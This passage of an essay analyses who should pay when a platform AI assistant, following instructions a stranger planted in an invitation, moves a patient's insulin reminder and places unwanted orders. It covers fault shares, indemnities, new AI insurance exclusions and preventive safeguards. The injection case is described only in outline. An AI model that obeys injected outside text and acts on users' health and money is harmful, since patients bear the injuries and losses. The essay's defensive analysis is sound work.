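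That suits Siri AI in one respect, because it separates the original model's maker from whoever later adapted it. If Google supplied the original, Google and Apple would have different places in the diagram. In the diary incident, the safety features would probably matter most. They would implicate both the OS vendor, whose assistant had too few limits, and the developer, whose functions had no checks. The model's apparent goal is much weaker evidence of either company's intent, because the stranger supplied it.

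A diagram can show that the order passed two points where safeguards were missing, but it probably can't show that one gap accounts for 50% of the loss and the other for 40%. Somebody still has to judge that. The other two proposals also require that judgement, and none of the three would produce the shares assumed here. Yao's questions seem the most useful of the three for a patient, because they distinguish an email that went wrong from an order nobody requested.

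### Which company should pay first

There are good practical reasons to let patients collect from the OS vendor first. Patients can find it, it can pay, and it can fix a weakness once for every app. If 2,000 developers each spent $3,000 (both figures are guesses) protecting their functions from injected instructions, they would spend $6 million in total, and some would get it wrong. An OS vendor might provide much of the same protection for less.

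The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the models when their choices contribute to the harm. For most platform assistants, the OS vendor and the lab are the same company or close partners.

An OS vendor that always paid first might protect itself by excluding small health apps from its assistant, demanding more insurance from their developers, or requiring confirmation for every action. Some patients would lose a feature they depend on, particularly those who find an app's screens hard to use.

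The case for making the developer pay is that it knows the reminder is for insulin. It also chose to expose the function, presumably hoping to gain customers. But the developer could be one person with a modest income, and making that person pay first would often mean that nobody pays. In the variant, the argument that the developer chose to expose the function also disappears.

It is better to let patients collect from the OS vendor and let the vendor seek repayment from a careless developer. The developer then still has a reason to check its functions, and the OS vendor bears the risk that the developer can't pay. The vendor can bear that risk more easily than a patient can, partly because it can decide which developers' functions its assistant may call.

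### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Insurance should make these disputes less painful, but insurers have started to exclude AI. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026) calls this "silent AI" in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of Verisk that drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

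Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three exclusion forms. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that arise out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Form CG 35 08 applies to cover for products and completed work. Jones Day (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has written its own exclusion, which it calls "absolute".

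The hospital bill is the loss most exposed to these forms because it comes from a bodily injury. An insurer would say that the injury arose out of generative AI because a language model moved the reminder, while the developer would say that it arose out of an ordinary reminder function. As Verisk describes the forms, they depend on what caused the injury, not whose AI it was. The policy of a developer in the screen-automation variant could therefore exclude the claim even though the developer never used or invited any AI. The developer might also lose the insurer's help with legal costs, which could easily exceed $28,000.

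It won't be clear how many developers this affects until existing policies come up for renewal. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) expects insurers to quickly adopt some kind of AI exclusion across most types of cover.

General liability insurance wouldn't ordinarily cover the $448,000 in orders, because the patients lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. The developer would need professional liability cover, which pays for financial losses caused by mistakes in a company's work. It would claim the $35,000 cost of notices under a cyber policy.

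Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Their policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access. The head of Armilla AI, which sells cover for AI risks, said the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. The diary incident has an attacker, which should help a claim. But the assistant used access it had been given, so an insurer could still argue that there was no unauthorised access.

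Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations at once. For example, a stranger could cause such losses by sending the same invitation to the users of 50 different apps. Claims Journal also reports that several companies sell policies specifically for AI, covering risks such as false output and poor performance. An app developer should check whether such a policy covers only its own AI or also another company's assistant.

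### The $511,000 under three rules

The calculation assumes that every loss is legally recoverable, that no bank refunds the orders and that no insurer pays. These assumptions favor the patients, since American negligence law might not compensate them for the orders at all. The patients lost $476,000, and the developer has already spent the other $35,000 on notices.

If the developer has to indemnify everyone, it reimburses the $476,000 and pays for the notices, bearing the whole $511,000 loss. Apple's indemnity probably isn't that broad, because it doesn't clearly cover Apple's own negligence.

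If the companies divide the $511,000 loss by fault and all of them can pay, the OS vendor bears 50%, the model provider 10% and the developer 40%, or $204,400. The developer has already spent $35,000, so it pays another $169,400.

Suppose the developer becomes insolvent after sending the notices and has nothing left. Under joint and several liability, the patients still receive their $476,000. The other two companies pay it in proportion to their fault, five parts to one. The developer's estate could claim part of the notice costs from them, but they would offset that against the larger sums it owes them.

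| Rule | OS vendor | Model provider | App developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer indemnifies everyone | $0 | $0 | $511,000 |
| Fault shares, all solvent | $255,500 | $51,100 | $204,400 |
| Same shares, developer insolvent, joint and several liability | $396,667 | $79,333 | $35,000 |

The developer's insolvency costs the OS vendor an extra $141,167 and the model provider an extra $28,233. Under several-only liability, $190,400 of the patients' losses would go unpaid instead. The indemnity in the first row would be nearly worthless against an insolvent developer, so an OS vendor that relied on it could end up with the outcome in the third row.

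Using a single set of percentages for both losses is a simplification, because a jury would probably blame the developer more for the reminder than for the orders. But raising the developer's share of the hospital bill from 40% to 70% would shift only $8,400 between the companies, while a change of ten percentage points on the orders would shift $44,800. The companies therefore have more reason to fight over the orders, even though the hospital claim is legally stronger.

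### The same loss with screen automation

In the variant, the developer exposed nothing. This example assumes that the OS vendor bears 75% of the loss ($383,250), the model provider 15% ($76,650), and the developer, whose app would email a report to any address, 10% ($51,100). Google is both the OS vendor and the model provider when Gemini operates an Android app, so it would bear $459,900.

An indemnity that covered everything would still make the developer pay $511,000, even though it never allowed the assistant into its app. The indemnity in Google's recent agreement with developers is narrower, and the diary app's developer has probably not breached the agreement.

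If the developer is insolvent, the OS vendor pays $396,667, the model provider $79,333 and the developer $35,000, as in the main version. The developer's percentage doesn't change this split, because the other two companies' shares are still five to one. But a solvent developer is much better off with no share than with 10%, because joint liability lets a patient demand the full amount from a developer with any share at all. The developer then has to try to recover the rest from Google.

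### Changing the shares before anything happens

The developer can prevent the most loss for the least money. If it left out the dose-reminder function, sent reports only to saved addresses and limited spending to $100 per patient, the remaining loss would be at most $70,000, all from orders. Even if the developer's share stayed at 40%, it would bear no more than $28,000 instead of $204,400, and its share would probably fall too. The programming might take a few days, and patients would have to do a little more by hand.

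The developer should also ask its insurer in writing whether an AI exclusion applies to another company's assistant. If so, it may have to pay a higher premium to remove or narrow the exclusion, or buy separate cover. In the variant, the developer has fewer options, but restricting the addresses inside the app would still help, as long as the assistant can't add new ones through the app's screens.

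The OS vendor could bar its assistant from changing medication reminders after reading outside text, and could show where an address or an order came from before asking for approval. Both steps would interrupt some legitimate tasks. The vendor could also keep a record on the user's phone of what the model read and did. This would help the vendor prove a developer's or a patient's part in a loss, though it wouldn't prevent the loss and might also prove the vendor's own fault.

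An OS vendor could also promise not to seek recourse from small developers except for deliberate wrongdoing. In the main version, it would waive a claim of $169,400 (the developer's share minus what it has already spent on notices), but it would often lose much less than that, because a small developer couldn't have paid the claim. The promise might encourage more developers to expose functions, but careless ones would have less to fear, so the OS vendor would need to check their functions before its assistant could call them.

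The model provider can test the exact version it supplies for resistance to injected instructions, give the OS vendor the results, and state which actions the model shouldn't take without a separate check. If the OS vendor ignores that advice, the provider has a good argument for bearing less than 10% of the loss. But the testing costs money, and the results would show a court what the provider knew. The provider and the OS vendor are the two companies most able to negotiate a split in advance. They could agree on percentages, a cap and who keeps the records. This would take some lawyers' time and mean a lower fee for whichever company accepts more of the risk.
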